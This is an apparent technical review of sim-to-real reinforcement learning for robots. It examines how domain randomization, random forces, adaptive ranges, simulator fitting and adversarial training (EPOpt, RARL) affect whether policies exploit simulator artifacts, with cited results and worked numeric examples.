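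With randomization, the top speed of the soft-jointed trot fell from 1.1 to 0.9 metres per second. Xie and colleagues measured the same difference on the physical robot, so the extra speed was real and randomization had made the policy more cautious. In a simulation-only study, the drop could have been mistaken for a sign that the policy had stopped exploiting the simulator's errors.

Randomizing only the delay worked much better. Policies trained with fixed dynamics failed once the delay exceeded 17 ms, but a policy trained with delays randomized up to 20 ms could handle 32 ms both in simulation and on the robot. Xie and colleagues therefore recommend identifying the modelling errors that threaten transfer and randomizing only those parameters. This advice is sensible for known errors such as delay, but it does not help with unknown bugs.

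### A bicycle robot and its simulator

Newer robots move much more violently, which makes contact harder to simulate accurately. In *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot*, Jenelten, Ishtaweera and colleagues (2026) trained a two-wheeled robot that steers, drives its rear wheel and moves a jointed upper body to balance and jump. They varied friction, mass, the centre of mass and joint friction, and gave the robot random pushes.

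Policies trained with and without this randomization performed about equally well in simulation, apart from slightly lower average speeds without it. The Fetch study did not report an equivalent comparison. If the unrandomized policy had gained much from an exploit that randomization removed, it should have done clearly better in simulation, so the similar results make such an exploit unlikely. They do not rule out an exploit that both policies used, or one that did not improve speed or survival.

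The researchers dealt with one known artifact by changing the simulator. Isaac Sim can limit the speed of a robot's moving parts, but they found that it does this by adding artificial external forces. A policy could learn to run into the limit and use the resulting push, and none of the quantities they randomized would have switched those forces off. They disabled the limits in the engine and instead ended an episode whenever a joint moved too fast. They describe this change as a precaution and do not report a policy that had learned to use the forces.

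Another problem appeared during tests on an indoor course, where the robot had to weave between poles, ride up a ramp, jump a 1.2-metre gap and land on a staircase. If it approached the ramp too slowly, its rear wheel hit the front edge of the stairs before the robot landed. This strategy worked in simulation, but on the real robot it burst tyres and broke rims and even carbon frames.

The simulated wheel could survive an impact that would break the real one, so a policy that relied on such landings would be exploiting the simulator's failure to model breakage. Randomizing friction or mass leaves the simulated wheel unbreakable in every draw, but it can still discourage these landings. A robot that barely reaches the stairs in one draw may fall into the gap in another, and a policy that leaves more margin then earns a higher average return.

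Jenelten and colleagues say they mitigated this and two other failures that had not appeared in simulation by carefully randomizing and changing the course over several months. They wanted the policy to be conservative enough to avoid the failures but aggressive enough to finish the course. Because they changed both the randomization and the course, we can't tell how much each contributed. The final policy completed 99% of simulated runs and 8 of 10 on the robot, which fell both times just after landing on the stairs.

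### Why the bicycle still fell

Even extensive randomization left differences between simulation and reality that had little to do with exploits. On a flat indoor circuit, the robot averaged 6.85 seconds per lap, compared with 6.1 in simulation. Jenelten and colleagues attribute the gap to inaccurate simulation of motor dynamics and rolling resistance. If the simulator has too little rolling resistance, almost any policy will be faster in it, even one that hasn't learned to exploit the error.

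On a mountain-bike trail in Zurich, they classified the causes of 67 failed runs. In 23 the robot left the track, in 20 it lost grip, in 14 it hit narrow obstacles that it mostly could not perceive, and in 10 its map of the ground was wrong. They conclude that what the robot could observe limited it more than its dynamics did. We would learn very little about whether the policy had learned simulator exploits by counting falls on a trail like this.

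The 20 slips happened even though training had varied the friction coefficients from 0.5 to 1.2, a range the researchers had chosen conservatively. They had also corrected a flaw in how their software sampled friction. A surface has a static coefficient, which applies before a wheel slips, and a dynamic one, which applies while it slides and cannot be higher. The standard program drew the two independently from the same range and lowered the dynamic value to match the static one whenever it was higher. As a result, a wheel kept all its grip when it began to slide on half of the simulated surfaces, so sliding there was less of a problem for the policy. The corrected program draws the dynamic value first and then a static value at least as high. This keeps the same range but produces far fewer surfaces with equal coefficients.

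### Racing drones and memorized commands

A policy for a racing drone has fewer chances to exploit contact forces, because a drone that flies well touches nothing. But if the simulated drone responds identically to the same commands every time, the policy could learn a fixed sequence of commands for the course and ignore where the drone actually is. This would exploit perfect repeatability, as the Khepera controller did when it circled its arena with exact right-angle turns.

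In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) say they randomized partly to prevent policies from memorizing control sequences. They varied thrust, torque, drag and inertia by 10%, mass by 5%, and the delay before a command takes effect by up to 40 ms. They also varied the drone's starting position, speed and orientation.

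They did not test whether the randomization has this effect. Their main experiment compares five ways of training, which differ in the opponents a policy meets and in how its network processes them, but all five randomize the dynamics. The varied starting positions alone might have prevented memorization, since a fixed sequence that clears a gate from one position may miss it from half a metre to the side.

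A simple, direct test would be to shift the simulated drone slightly during a lap and measure how much the policy's commands change. A policy that had memorized the course would barely change its commands, while one that uses its observations would steer back. Running this test on policies trained with and without randomized dynamics, but with the same variation in starting positions, would show what randomizing the dynamics contributed.

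The finished policy almost certainly uses its observations. In each of 13 solo trials on the real course, it completed all three laps, passing through 21 gates, each 1.5 metres square. The fastest trial took about 16 seconds, during which the policy sent about 800 commands. A drone that ignored its observations would drift too far in that time to pass through every gate. The hardware results are therefore good evidence against memorization in this policy, but without a comparison they cannot show that randomization prevented it.

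### Adding the missing wake

Geles and colleagues ran a controlled comparison for a different simulator error. A drone's propellers push a turbulent stream of air downwards, and another drone that flies through this wake loses stability. A simulator that treats each drone separately leaves out the wake. The researchers approximated it by releasing simulated particles beneath each rotor and using their motion to calculate the wind on nearby drones.

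They then flew two drones in 3-metre-radius circles, with the upper drone half a metre above the lower one. The upper drone could not see the lower one and simply kept flying. The lower drone started either alone or 0.1 or 0.5 seconds behind the upper one. The researchers made 15 flights in each configuration and compared policies trained with and without the simulated wake.

Without wake training, the drone held its height well when alone but less well when following another drone, and it did not move out of the disturbed air. After the longer delay, it lagged further and further behind. With wake training, it kept a steady height in every configuration. It sped up, overtook the drone above and stayed in front, where the air was calmer.

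It would be a stretch to call the first behaviour an exploit, because the policy gained little from the missing wake beyond not having to avoid it. Still, of these studies, this experiment comes closest to testing whether a policy relies on a particular artifact. It changed one specific part of the physics, and the policy's behaviour changed in a specific way that fits that physics. The policy could not have learned to overtake from the parameters that Geles and colleagues randomize, since a drone with 10% more drag still meets undisturbed air beneath its neighbour.

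## Comparisons of ranges and kinds of randomization

Most of these robot trials compared one randomization scheme with no randomization. An engineer also has to choose the width and centre of each range, and could disturb the simulation in another way instead. Moving or widening a range changes the share of parameter draws in which an exploit earns reward. A random force can disrupt an exploit within a single draw, even when every draw has the artifact.

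### Random forces in place of random parameters

*Crossing the Gap* (Valassakis, Ding and Johns, 2020) compared several kinds of randomization on a Sawyer robot arm, with training in MuJoCo. In the reaching task, the arm had 6 seconds to bring its tip within 1 cm of a point above a table. In the pushing task, it had 8 seconds to push a block to within 3 cm of a target. In the sliding task, it had to tilt a cardboard plate to slide an object to within 2.3 cm of a target without letting it fall off.

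They trained policies in these ways:

- **Random parameters.** At the start of each episode the program sampled masses, friction, joint damping, controller gains, delays and noise levels, up to 67 parameters in all.
- **Random forces.** The physical parameters stayed fixed, but at every time step the program applied new random forces, averaging zero, to the joints and the object. This required only 7 to 13 settings.
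- **Random forces with observation noise.** The program also added noise and delays to what the policy observed.
- **Explicit identification.** One network estimated the simulator's parameters from recent motion and passed the estimates to the policy.
- **Probing.** A separate policy first moved the arm for ten time steps, and a network condensed the resulting motion into ten numbers that described the dynamics for the main policy.

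Each policy made seven runs per goal on the robot, with three goals for reaching, three for pushing and one for sliding. The table gives the number of successes, calculated from the reported rates. The policies in the first four rows had no memory.

| Training | Reaching | Pushing | Sliding | Object fell off the plate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No randomization | 4 of 21 | 4 of 21 | 0 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
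| Random parameters | 13 of 21 | 7 of 21 | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| Random forces | 18 of 21 | 17 of 21 | 1 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| Random forces and observation noise | 15 of 21 | 8 of 21 | 0 of 7 | 1 of 7 |
| Explicit identification | 0 of 21 | Too dangerous to run | 0 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| Probing | 1 of 21 | 8 of 21 | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |

Random forces gave the best results, although the researchers spent several days tuning the parameter ranges and only a few hours tuning the forces. They conclude that random forces work at least as well as randomized parameters when there is little time for tuning. They don't claim that forces would still give better results after weeks of tuning the parameter ranges.

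Noise and delays in the observations, rather than the varied masses and friction, may explain much of the gap on the pushing task, however. The random-parameter scheme included this noise and delay, and adding them to the random forces cut the number of successful pushes from 17 to 8, about the same as the 7 for random parameters. There are also fewer than 21 independent trials, because each of the three goals was tried seven times. A policy that always reached one goal and never the other two would also score 7 of 21.

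The policies trained without randomization succeeded in every simulated test of all three tasks, so an exploit could not show up as a higher score. Valassakis and colleagues did not measure any simulator artifacts, and they attribute the benefit of random forces to the greater variety of states that the policy encounters in training.

### Why a random force can spoil an exact exploit

In simplified form, the engine computes motion with random forces from

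$$M(q)\,\dot v + c(q, v) = \tau + f_{\text{contact}} + f_r,$$

where q and v are the positions and velocities, M contains the masses and inertias, c collects effects such as gravity, τ is the motor torque and f_r is the random force. The contact solver receives positions and velocities that the random force has already changed. The engineer therefore doesn't need to know which solver setting causes an artifact in order to disturb a behaviour that uses it.

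If the stamping walker's foot comes down at 2 metres per second in an engine with 4 ms time steps, it moves 8 mm per step. When the engine first registers contact, the foot may therefore be anywhere from 0 to 8 mm below the floor. To get the largest push, the walker has to time its stamp so that the foot is just above the floor at one step and nearly 8 mm below it at the next. If the foot would have been half a millimetre above the floor and a random force lowers it by 1 mm, the engine registers contact one step earlier, at a depth of only half a millimetre, and the walker gets almost no push.

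The exploit then no longer works every time. Suppose an episode contains 50 stamps, each of which works with probability 0.98, and a single failure makes the walker fall. All 50 work in only 36% of episodes. With the returns from the earlier example (150 when stamping works, 20 when it doesn't and 100 for honest walking), stamping averages 67, which is less than honest walking earns. If each stamp works with probability 0.995, stamping averages 121 and is still the better strategy, so the forces have to be strong enough to make stamps fail more often than that. Memory doesn't help the policy predict the forces, because each one is independent of those before it. But a policy that observes its foot can correct a small displacement before landing.

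Random forces are much less effective against an artifact that a policy can exploit without precision. The PhysX bug threw the can out of its basket from about nine in ten resting poses, so a random force that nudges the can would usually move it from one such pose to another.

### Ranges that grow with success

Tuning dozens of ranges by hand is slow, so Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues at OpenAI automated it in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019). They used their method, automatic domain randomization, to train a policy in MuJoCo that turned the faces of a Rubik's cube with a five-fingered robot hand. Ordinary software worked out which faces to turn.

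1. At the start, each range contains a single value, based on measurements of the real hand.
2. In some episodes, the program sets one randomly chosen parameter to the lower or upper end of its range and samples the others as usual. It records how many goals the policy achieves.
3. Once it has enough results for that end of the range, it averages them. If the average is above an upper threshold, it moves that end outwards by a fixed step. If the average is below a lower threshold, it moves the end inwards.
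4. In the remaining episodes, the program samples every parameter uniformly from its current range.

The method varied sizes, friction, gravity, delays, slack in the motors and sensor noise. It also applied disturbances generated by random neural networks, which nobody had trained to be harmful. To measure how far the ranges had grown, the researchers used the entropy

$$H = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} \log\left(\phi_i^H - \phi_i^L\right),$$

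where d is the number of parameters and φᵢᴸ and φᵢᴴ are the ends of the i-th range. Doubling the width of every range raises H by about 0.69. The formula counts only width, so H rises just as much when a range grows into values where an artifact pays as when it grows into values where it doesn't.

The policy ran on the real hand without having trained on it. Packt Hub, a technology news site, quotes the researchers as reporting a 60% success rate for solving the cube, and 20% for the hardest scrambles. OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a robot hand* (2019), the post that announced the work, reports that the system could handle disturbances that were absent from its training, such as prods from a stuffed giraffe.

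Akkaya and colleagues say that automatic randomization vastly improved transfer, but the solve rates alone cannot show how much the growing ranges contributed. During several months of training, which covered about 13,000 years of simulated experience, the researchers also changed the simulator, the randomization algorithm and the network. They report that better modelling of the hand's coupled finger joints, together with calibration, improved performance significantly. The tests they describe measure performance and adaptation, not whether the policy relied on simulator artifacts.

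The rule for moving the ranges depends only on simulated success, and it could even preserve an exploit. Suppose a walker's training starts with floor damping fixed at 3, and the stamping artifact appears below 5. Every early draw contains the artifact, so the walker learns to stamp. The range grows until its upper end passes 5, where stamping fails. Performance at that end falls below the lower threshold, so the program lowers that end again, removing the draws that would have penalized stamping.

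The policy does learn from the episodes at the ends of the ranges, so it might discover there how to walk without the artifact, but these episodes can be rare. If the program varies 60 parameters and spends half its episodes testing the ends of ranges, it tests the upper end of the damping range in about 0.4% of episodes. The artifact would then be present in more than 99% of training, far above the break-even share of 62%. This conclusion follows from the rule and the invented returns, not from anything the OpenAI researchers observed.

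### What a policy's memory holds

The OpenAI researchers hoped that wide randomization ranges would force the policy to learn to adapt. They argue that a network of limited size cannot memorize a separate solution for every simulated world, so a policy with memory has to infer how its current world behaves. They report clear signs of this inference in the policy's recurrent memory while it ran.

Their argument about limited size doesn't apply to shared artifacts, because a single exploit works in every world and takes no extra capacity. If the artifact depends on a parameter, adaptation may even help preserve the exploit, since a policy with memory can stamp where stamping works and walk elsewhere. Automatic randomization then keeps widening the damping range because the policy succeeds at both ends, even though it still uses the exploit in some draws.

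A policy may not use the information its memory contains about the sampled parameters. Researchers can check whether the memory contains this information by training a second network to predict a parameter, such as friction, from it. They can test whether the policy uses the information by replacing or erasing the memory and seeing how the policy's behaviour changes.

Valassakis and colleagues tried both kinds of test on their identification methods, though only in simulation. The network that estimated parameters explicitly had an average error of 11 to 13% of the range. The ten-number code from the probing method barely differed between three very different sets of dynamics. Yet when they replaced that code with random noise, success at reaching fell from 95% to 2%. The policy clearly depended on its code, but this doesn't prove that it was adapting to the dynamics. It may have failed only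 because it was never given random noise in training.

They add that different combinations of parameters can produce the same motion, so a policy often cannot recover the individual values. But an exploit requires much less information. To decide whether to stamp, the walker only has to detect whether the floor gave it extra speed last time, which does not require an estimate of the floor's damping. Poor parameter estimates therefore do not rule out an exploit that the policy uses only in some draws.

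More recent work suggests that memory alone often captures hidden parameters poorly. *PrivilegedDreamer* (Byrd, Crandell and colleagues, 2025) extends Dreamer, a method that trains policies inside a learned simulator with memory, by adding a network trained explicitly to estimate hidden values such as mass and friction. Average reward across five simulated tasks rose by 41%. The gain was only about 7% for a walker on floors of varying friction, but much larger for a robot arm sorting objects by mass (555 against 168 points), where the hidden value determined the correct action. The study did not test for artifacts, but it suggests that a policy benefits most from identifying the hidden values when its reward depends heavily on doing so. This would also be the case for an exploit that gains a lot under some values and loses a lot under others.

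### Ranges in the wrong place

A badly placed range can create a new reliance, much as doubled noise did for the light-seeking Khepera in 1995. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (Danesh, Wabartha and colleagues, 2025) describes three examples for a four-legged robot. If the friction range is too high, the policy learns to depend on grip that the real floor doesn't provide, and the robot slips and falls. If the mass range is too high, the robot holds its body too far off the ground and tips over. If the mass range is too low, it crouches, which strains its joints and makes its feet more likely to hit things.

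They point out that simulated return doesn't reveal these failures, because the policy walks well in the dynamics it trained on. Their evidence is pictures and descriptions, without failure rates, so it shows what can go wrong but not how often. It also concerns wrong parameter values rather than simulator artifacts, but the effect on training is similar because every draw rewards a behaviour that the robot cannot carry out.

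In the friction case, suppose a fast gait slips whenever the friction coefficient is below 0.8, and the real floor has a coefficient of 0.6. The fast gait has a return of 150 when it grips and 20 when it slips, while a cautious gait has a return of 100 on every floor. With uniform sampling and no memory, the average returns are as follows:

| Friction range in training | Share of draws where the fast gait grips | Average return of the fast gait |
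|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 1.2 | 100% | 150 |
| 0.5 to 1.2 | 57% | 94 |
| 0.5 to 1.4 | 67% | 107 |

The first range leaves out the real floor, so the fast gait never slips in training. Extending the range down to 0.5 makes the cautious gait the better choice. But if the engineer then raises the upper end to 1.4, the fast gait is better again, even though the range is wider and still includes the real floor. Widening a range makes a policy more cautious only if it adds enough draws in which the risky behaviour fails.

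### Speed lost to wide ranges

Even well-placed ranges have a drawback. Czechmanowski, Węgrzynowski and colleagues (2025) measured it in *On learning racing policies with reinforcement learning*, using a one-eighth-scale remote-controlled car on a 17-metre track. They first fitted a model of the car to 36 minutes of human driving. In each training episode, they multiplied parameters of the model by random factors centred on 1, with a standard deviation of 0, 0.02, 0.05 or 0.1. They varied only tyre friction for some policies and all the parameters, including mass and weight distribution, for others.

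These ranges are very narrow compared with those for the Fetch arm, but randomization still clearly slowed the car over 20 test laps per setting. As friction varied more, lap times tended to rise, while the car spent less time off the track or strayed less far. Varying all the parameters led to longer lap times and more driving off the track than varying friction alone.

Czechmanowski and colleagues explain that their policy had no memory and could not infer how its current car behaved, so it had to choose a racing line that would work for all the simulated cars. They chose a policy trained with a 2% standard deviation in friction. It averaged 5.77 seconds per lap on the real car, compared with 5.94 seconds for an expert human driver.

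The longer lap times, like the Laikago's slower trot, do not show that randomization removed an exploit. The researchers wanted a simulator that would be "difficult or near impossible to exploit," which is partly why they modeled this particular car instead of using a general-purpose engine. They did not test whether the simulator could be exploited, or measure how much the policies relied on any artifact.

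A policy trained in a simulator that did not model steering and motor lag averaged 6.79 seconds per lap, about a second slower than the chosen policy. It steered too late because its simulated car had always responded immediately. The researchers conclude that randomization cannot fully make up for an inaccurate model.

### Fitting the simulator before randomizing it

An engineer can reduce the drawbacks of wide ranges by first fitting the parameters to data from the robot and then varying them only a little, as in the *PIN-WM* pushing experiments.

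An early version of this approach is SimOpt, which Chebotar, Handa and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Closing the Sim-to-Real Loop*. It alternates between training a policy and correcting the distribution of simulator parameters:

1. The program trains a policy on the current distribution.
2. The robot runs that policy three times.
3. The program runs the same policy in thousands of simulators with different parameters and compares each simulated motion with the real one.
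4. It shifts the distribution towards parameters that give similar motions, limits how far the distribution can move at once, and starts again.

With φ for the settings of the distribution and D for the difference between a simulated and a real motion, each correction looks for

$$\min_{\phi_{i+1}} \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p_{\phi_{i+1}}}\left[D(\text{motion}_{\xi}, \text{motion}_{\text{real}})\right]
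\quad \text{subject to} \quad D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(p_{\phi_{i+1}} \,\|\, p_{\phi_i}\right) \le \varepsilon.$$

The second expression limits how far the new distribution can move from the old one, on which the current policy was trained.

Chebotar and colleagues tested SimOpt on two robot arms. One had to swing a peg on a soft rope into a hole. It missed at first, but after two rounds of corrections it succeeded in 18 of 20 trials. The other had to open a drawer. At first one finger pushed too hard on the handle and forced the gripper open, but after one round the robot opened the drawer in all 20 trials. The researchers measured success but didn't measure whether the policies relied on simulator artifacts. They also didn't test policies trained with very wide ranges on these robots.

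"Closing the Sim-to-Real Loop" reports tests of wide ranges in simulation. When the peg and rope varied too much, many sampled versions of the task had no solution because the peg was too large for its hole or the rope was too short. In the drawer task, the policy learned to open the drawer when the cabinet's sideways position varied with a standard deviation of 2 cm, but at 10 cm it reached the handle without opening the drawer. Still more variation could make the physics simulation break down. Very wide ranges may therefore remove an exploit only because the policy fails to learn the task, and they may introduce new artifacts.

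SimOpt has an advantage over fitting a simulator to old recordings, because the real robot runs the policy that has just trained in the simulator. If that policy stamps, the new recordings show how the real robot moves when it stamps. If the artifact depends on a parameter such as damping, SimOpt can move the distribution towards values where the artifact disappears. But if every available value produces the artifact, SimOpt can only choose the parameters that match best, and it may distort some other parameter to compensate. A close match in motion therefore does not show that each fitted value is correct. Chebotar and colleagues noticed that estimates of the joints' flexibility and damping varied together, since more damping can offset too much flexibility.

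The racing car shows another limit of fitting. Czechmanowski and colleagues trained one policy that set the car's wheel speed directly and another that could change it only gradually. With the same randomization, the two did about equally well in simulation. On the real track, the direct policy often went more than 20 cm over the boundary and never completed 10 laps without crashing. The gradual policy could request an acceleration of at most 5 metres per second squared, the highest value in the recordings used to fit the model, so its speed commands stayed closer to conditions the model had data for. The researchers did not determine whether the direct policy relied on a model error outside those conditions or whether its abrupt commands were simply harder for the real car to follow.

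Danesh and colleagues used robot data more cautiously, to decide when a range was wide enough. They recorded ten runs of a safe walking policy on ANYmal-D, a four-legged robot. They trained several critics, networks that estimate future return, to give similar estimates in familiar simulated conditions and different estimates in unfamiliar ones. If the critics' estimates for the robot's recordings differed too much, the program kept the new policy off the robot, widened the range and trained further.

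With the extra body mass varying by up to 1 kg either way, the critics disagreed too much to pass the test. They passed after further training with up to 3 kg either way, so the researchers did not need the simulator's default of 5 kg. The researchers widened the friction range by the same method. The policy then completed every 60-second trial on concrete, carpet and coated terrazzo, including with a 3 kg load. This is good evidence of transfer, but the researchers did not report robot trials of the rejected policy or of one trained with the 5 kg range, so it doesn't show that the chosen range was necessary or better than the others.

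They also didn't test for artifacts, and their check could easily miss one, because recordings of normal walking don't show how the real floor responds to stamping. The critics are also all trained in the same simulator, so they may all predict a high return for stamping.

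## Training against an adversary that disturbs the dynamics

Random draws and pushes expose a policy's weak points only by chance. Adversarial methods train the policy more on conditions in which it does badly, either by selecting the worst episodes or by training a second learner to cause them.

### Learning from the worst episodes

Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016) note in *EPOpt* that deep networks are very good at exploiting regularities in a simulator, and that the policies they learn break easily when the model changes. Their method samples simulator parameters in the usual way but discards most of the episodes.

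1. The program samples 240 sets of parameters.
2. The policy runs one episode with each set.
3. The program ranks the 240 returns and keeps the episodes in the worst share, ε. With ε = 0.1 it keeps 24.
4. A standard learning algorithm updates the policy on those episodes only, and the process repeats.

This approximately maximizes the mean return over the worst tenth of draws. Under this tail objective, a stamping gait can lose even when 95% of draws contain the artifact. The approximation is rough because each draw gets only one episode, so a low return may come from an unlucky starting position instead of difficult physics.

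Training on only the worst episodes from the start made learning unstable. These episodes mostly teach the policy what to avoid, and an untrained policy also needs good episodes to learn from. Rajeswaran and colleagues therefore used all the episodes for the first 100 updates and only the worst fraction for the next 100. This order is poorly suited to preventing exploits, because the policy may already rely on one by the time training focuses on the episodes where it fails.

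The researchers tested the method in MuJoCo on a one-legged hopper, which earns reward for moving forward and staying upright. They varied its torso mass from 3 to 9, the friction coefficient from 1.5 to 2.5, and the damping and inertia of its joints. They then ran the trained policies on a grid of parameter values, and the table shows the spread of returns.

| Share of episodes used | Mean | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
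|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed simulator | 1710 | 414 | 1323 | 3272 |
| 100% | 3224 | 1354 | 3461 | 3604 |
| 50% | 3122 | 1196 | 3430 | 3567 |
| 10% | 3063 | 2848 | 3286 | 3396 |
| 5% | 2889 | 2633 | 2939 | 3083 |

Ordinary randomization nearly doubled the mean, accounting for most of its improvement. Training on the worst 10% then more than doubled the 10th percentile but reduced the median by 5%. Training on the worst half did not improve the 10th percentile, and training on the worst 5% instead of the worst 10% lowered every figure in the table.

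The median may have dropped 5% because the hopper gave up an exploit, or because it gave up a fast gait that was physically sound but risky on some of the simulated bodies. Even the lowest friction coefficient in the range, 1.5, gives very good grip, so the worst draws never penalized a gait for relying on high friction.

In another experiment, Rajeswaran and colleagues fixed the torso mass at 6 during training and varied only the other three parameters. The policy still coped with a broad range of torso masses, though a narrower one than when mass had varied too. They describe this as robustness to "unmodeled effects", but the simulator does model torso mass, and they only held it constant. The result shows that varying some parameters can prepare a policy for errors in another. It doesn't show the same for effects that the engine leaves out or calculates wrongly in every draw.

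### A second learner that applies forces

RARL does not need a list of parameters. Pinto and colleagues argue that nobody can list every way in which a simulator may differ from reality, so they train an adversary to push the simulated body instead. At every time step, the protagonist and the adversary both observe the state and act. The protagonist receives the task's reward r and the adversary receives −r. With μ for the protagonist's policy and ν for the adversary's, training looks for

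$$\max_{\mu}\,\min_{\nu}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} r(s_t, a^{\mu}_t, a^{\nu}_t)\Big].$$

This is a zero-sum game, since one learner's gain is always the other's loss. Solving it exactly is impractical for a body with continuous movements, so the algorithm alternates:

1. It freezes the adversary and trains the protagonist for a set number of updates.
2. It freezes the protagonist and trains the adversary for a set number of updates.
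3. It repeats both steps, 500 times for most tasks.

The adversary keeps learning because a protagonist could overfit to a fixed pattern of pushes. A limit on the adversary's force controls how bad the training episodes are, as ε does in EPOpt. With a limit of zero, the method is ordinary reinforcement learning. Raising the limit makes the episodes worse, and a strong enough adversary can prevent the task altogether. The paper does not report the limits it used, so it is hard to judge how large an error the adversary's pushes could imitate.

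The engineer also chooses where the adversary may push. Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies on each of five standard MuJoCo tasks, using different random starting points. The table gives the average return of the best policy from each method, tested without pushes.

| Task | Where the adversary pushes | Ordinary training | RARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum (a pole on a cart) | Centre of the pole | 1000 | 1000 |
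| HalfCheetah (a two-legged runner) | Torso and both feet | 5093 | 5444 |
| Swimmer (a three-link chain in fluid) | Centre of the body | 358 | 354 |
| Hopper (one leg) | Foot | 3614 | 3590 |
| Walker2d (two legs) | Both feet | 5418 | 5854 |

### Roots in robust control

The idea of treating an unknown disturbance as an opponent is much older than deep learning. In H-infinity control, an engineer designs a controller for the disturbance that does the most damage relative to its size. With y for the error in the system's output and w for the disturbance, the quantity to keep small is

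$$\sup_{w \neq 0}\; \frac{\sum_k \lVert y_k \rVert^2}{\sum_k \lVert w_k \rVert^2}.$$

Morimoto and Doya brought this game into reinforcement learning in 2005 with a method that trains a controller and a disturber together. RARL extends their method to deep networks.

A related line of work, on robust Markov decision processes, places the uncertainty in the transitions. For each state s and action a, the designer specifies a set U(s, a) of possible probabilities for the next state. The value of a state with n steps left is then

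$$V_n(s) = \max_a \min_{P \in U(s,a)} \sum_{s'} P(s')\,\big[\,r(s,a,s') + V_{n-1}(s')\,\big].$$

Nilim and El Ghaoui showed in 2005 how to solve such problems step by step when the states fit in a table.

In principle this approach can remove any exploit. Suppose the set of outcomes for a stamp includes the simulator's, in which the floor throws the foot upward, and the real one, in which the foot stays down. The minimum is the outcome that is worse for the walker, so stamping never gets credit for the extra speed. The designer needs to know only that the foot might stay down, not which solver setting causes the throw. But someone has to specify plausible outcomes for every state and action, and a legged robot has too many states for a table. RARL replaces these hand-written sets with whatever outcomes a limited push can produce, so whether it removes an exploit depends on what the push can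 do.

### What the higher scores could mean

RARL's best policies did about 7% better than the ordinary ones on HalfCheetah and 8% better on Walker2d, but about 1% worse on Hopper and Swimmer. Averaged over all 50 policies, RARL did better on all four tasks, partly because fewer of its training runs went badly.

If RARL had removed an exploit that raised the ordinary policy's return, the ordinary policy should score higher in tests without disturbances. It does so on Hopper and Swimmer, but only by a tiny margin, and RARL scores higher on HalfCheetah and Walker2d. These results give no sign that RARL removed a valuable exploit. Both methods may still have found the same exploit, and RARL's higher returns might even come from a better one that training against the adversary helped it find.

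Pinto and colleagues also changed the physics after training. They varied the torso mass and floor friction for HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, and the mass of the pendulum. When friction changed, the ordinary policies' returns fell sharply, while the RARL policies kept more of their performance. The RARL policies also did better when the researchers froze each policy and trained a new adversary against it, which is unsurprising because only the RARL policies had trained against an adversary before.

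All of these tests used MuJoCo, so a policy that relied on MuJoCo's contact solver could still rely on it at every mass and friction value. The results are good evidence that the policies are robust to the changes tested, but they don't measure reliance on simulator artifacts.

### Can a push stand in for a modelling error?

RARL rests on the premise that modelling errors act like extra forces. Pinto and colleagues give the example of a floor with more friction than expected, which acts like a force on the foot against its direction of motion. For moving bodies this is true as a matter of arithmetic. If the simulated and real velocities of a body of mass m differ by Δv after a time step Δt, a force of

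$$F = \frac{m\,\Delta v}{\Delta t}$$

would account for the difference. But the adversary must be able to apply that force, at the right place and within its limit.

In a hypothetical example, an adversary can push a walker's foot with up to 10 newtons, and the friction coefficient is 0.8 in simulation but 0.5 in reality. When the foot slides while pressed down with 30 newtons, the simulated friction force is 9 newtons too high. This is within the adversary's limit, so it can reproduce the error completely.

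The adversary can also disrupt an exploit that depends on timing, because a small force can change the time step at which the engine detects contact. Suppose the stamping foot from the earlier example is 0.5 mm above the floor at one 4 ms time step and 7.5 mm below it at the next, so the engine throws it upward at nearly 2 metres per second. Cancelling that speed within one step would take almost 500 newtons, about fifty times the adversary's limit. But a downward push of 10 newtons during the 20 ms before landing moves the foot by about 2 mm. The engine then detects contact one step earlier, at a depth of 1.5 mm, and throws the foot upward only a fifth as fast.

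The adversary observes the foot, so it can learn to do this at every stamp, whereas a random force would succeed only some of the time. Suppose the returns are as follows.

| Gait | No push | Most damaging permitted push |
|---|---|---|
| Stamping | 150 | 20 |
| Honest walking | 100 | 80 |

The adversary does best by pushing, whichever gait the protagonist uses. Against pushing, the protagonist gets 80 by walking and 20 by stamping, so training favours walking even though every simulated world contains the artifact.

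Now suppose the engine throws the foot upward at almost any contact, whatever its depth or timing, much as PhysX did with the can in its basket. If the 1 kg foot leaves the floor at 5.4 metres per second, the speed that corresponds to the overlap measured in that scene, it has a momentum of 5.4 newton-seconds. If a stride lasts a quarter of a second, an adversary that pushes against the foot the whole time can remove at most 2.5 newton-seconds, so the foot keeps more than half the momentum it gained from the artifact. If the exploit still returns 120 under the worst push and walking without it returns 80, training still favours the exploit.

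In general, with π_e for the policy that uses the artifact and π_h for the honest one, adversarial training favours the exploit when

$$\min_{\nu} J(\pi_e, \nu) > \min_{\nu} J(\pi_h, \nu).$$

Raising the force limit to about 22 newtons would let the adversary cancel the throw over a stride. But that force is more than twice the weight of the foot, and a policy that walks without exploiting the simulator would have to walk against it too.

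An adversary that only applies forces cannot expose some simulator errors. No push can break the bicycle robot's simulated wheel, so the policy cannot learn from the adversary that a hard impact breaks rims.

The adversaries that RARL trained resemble modelling errors in some respects. When the hopper's foot was on the ground, the adversary learned to counteract gravity and reduce friction, roughly as a slippery floor would. But training against forces does not reliably prepare a policy for other errors. *Taming the Adversary* compared several methods on simulated pendulums, with 20 training runs each. The table shows average costs for a single pole on a cart; lower is better.

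| Training | Normal conditions | Constant sideways force of 6 | Worst combination of masses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | 0.61 | 28.76 | 19.40 |
| Random masses | 0.78 | 53.59 | 11.78 |
| RARL | 0.59 | 28.48 | 21.85 |

The policies trained with random masses coped best with changed masses and worst with the force. RARL's adversary seems to have made very little difference. The force in the test was well above the 2.5 that the adversary could use in training, while the masses in the test were within the randomized range, which favours randomization in the last column. The results fit the premise better on a harder task with two linked poles. There, policies trained with forces, from either a learned adversary or random pushes, usually coped better with changed masses than policies trained on random masses.

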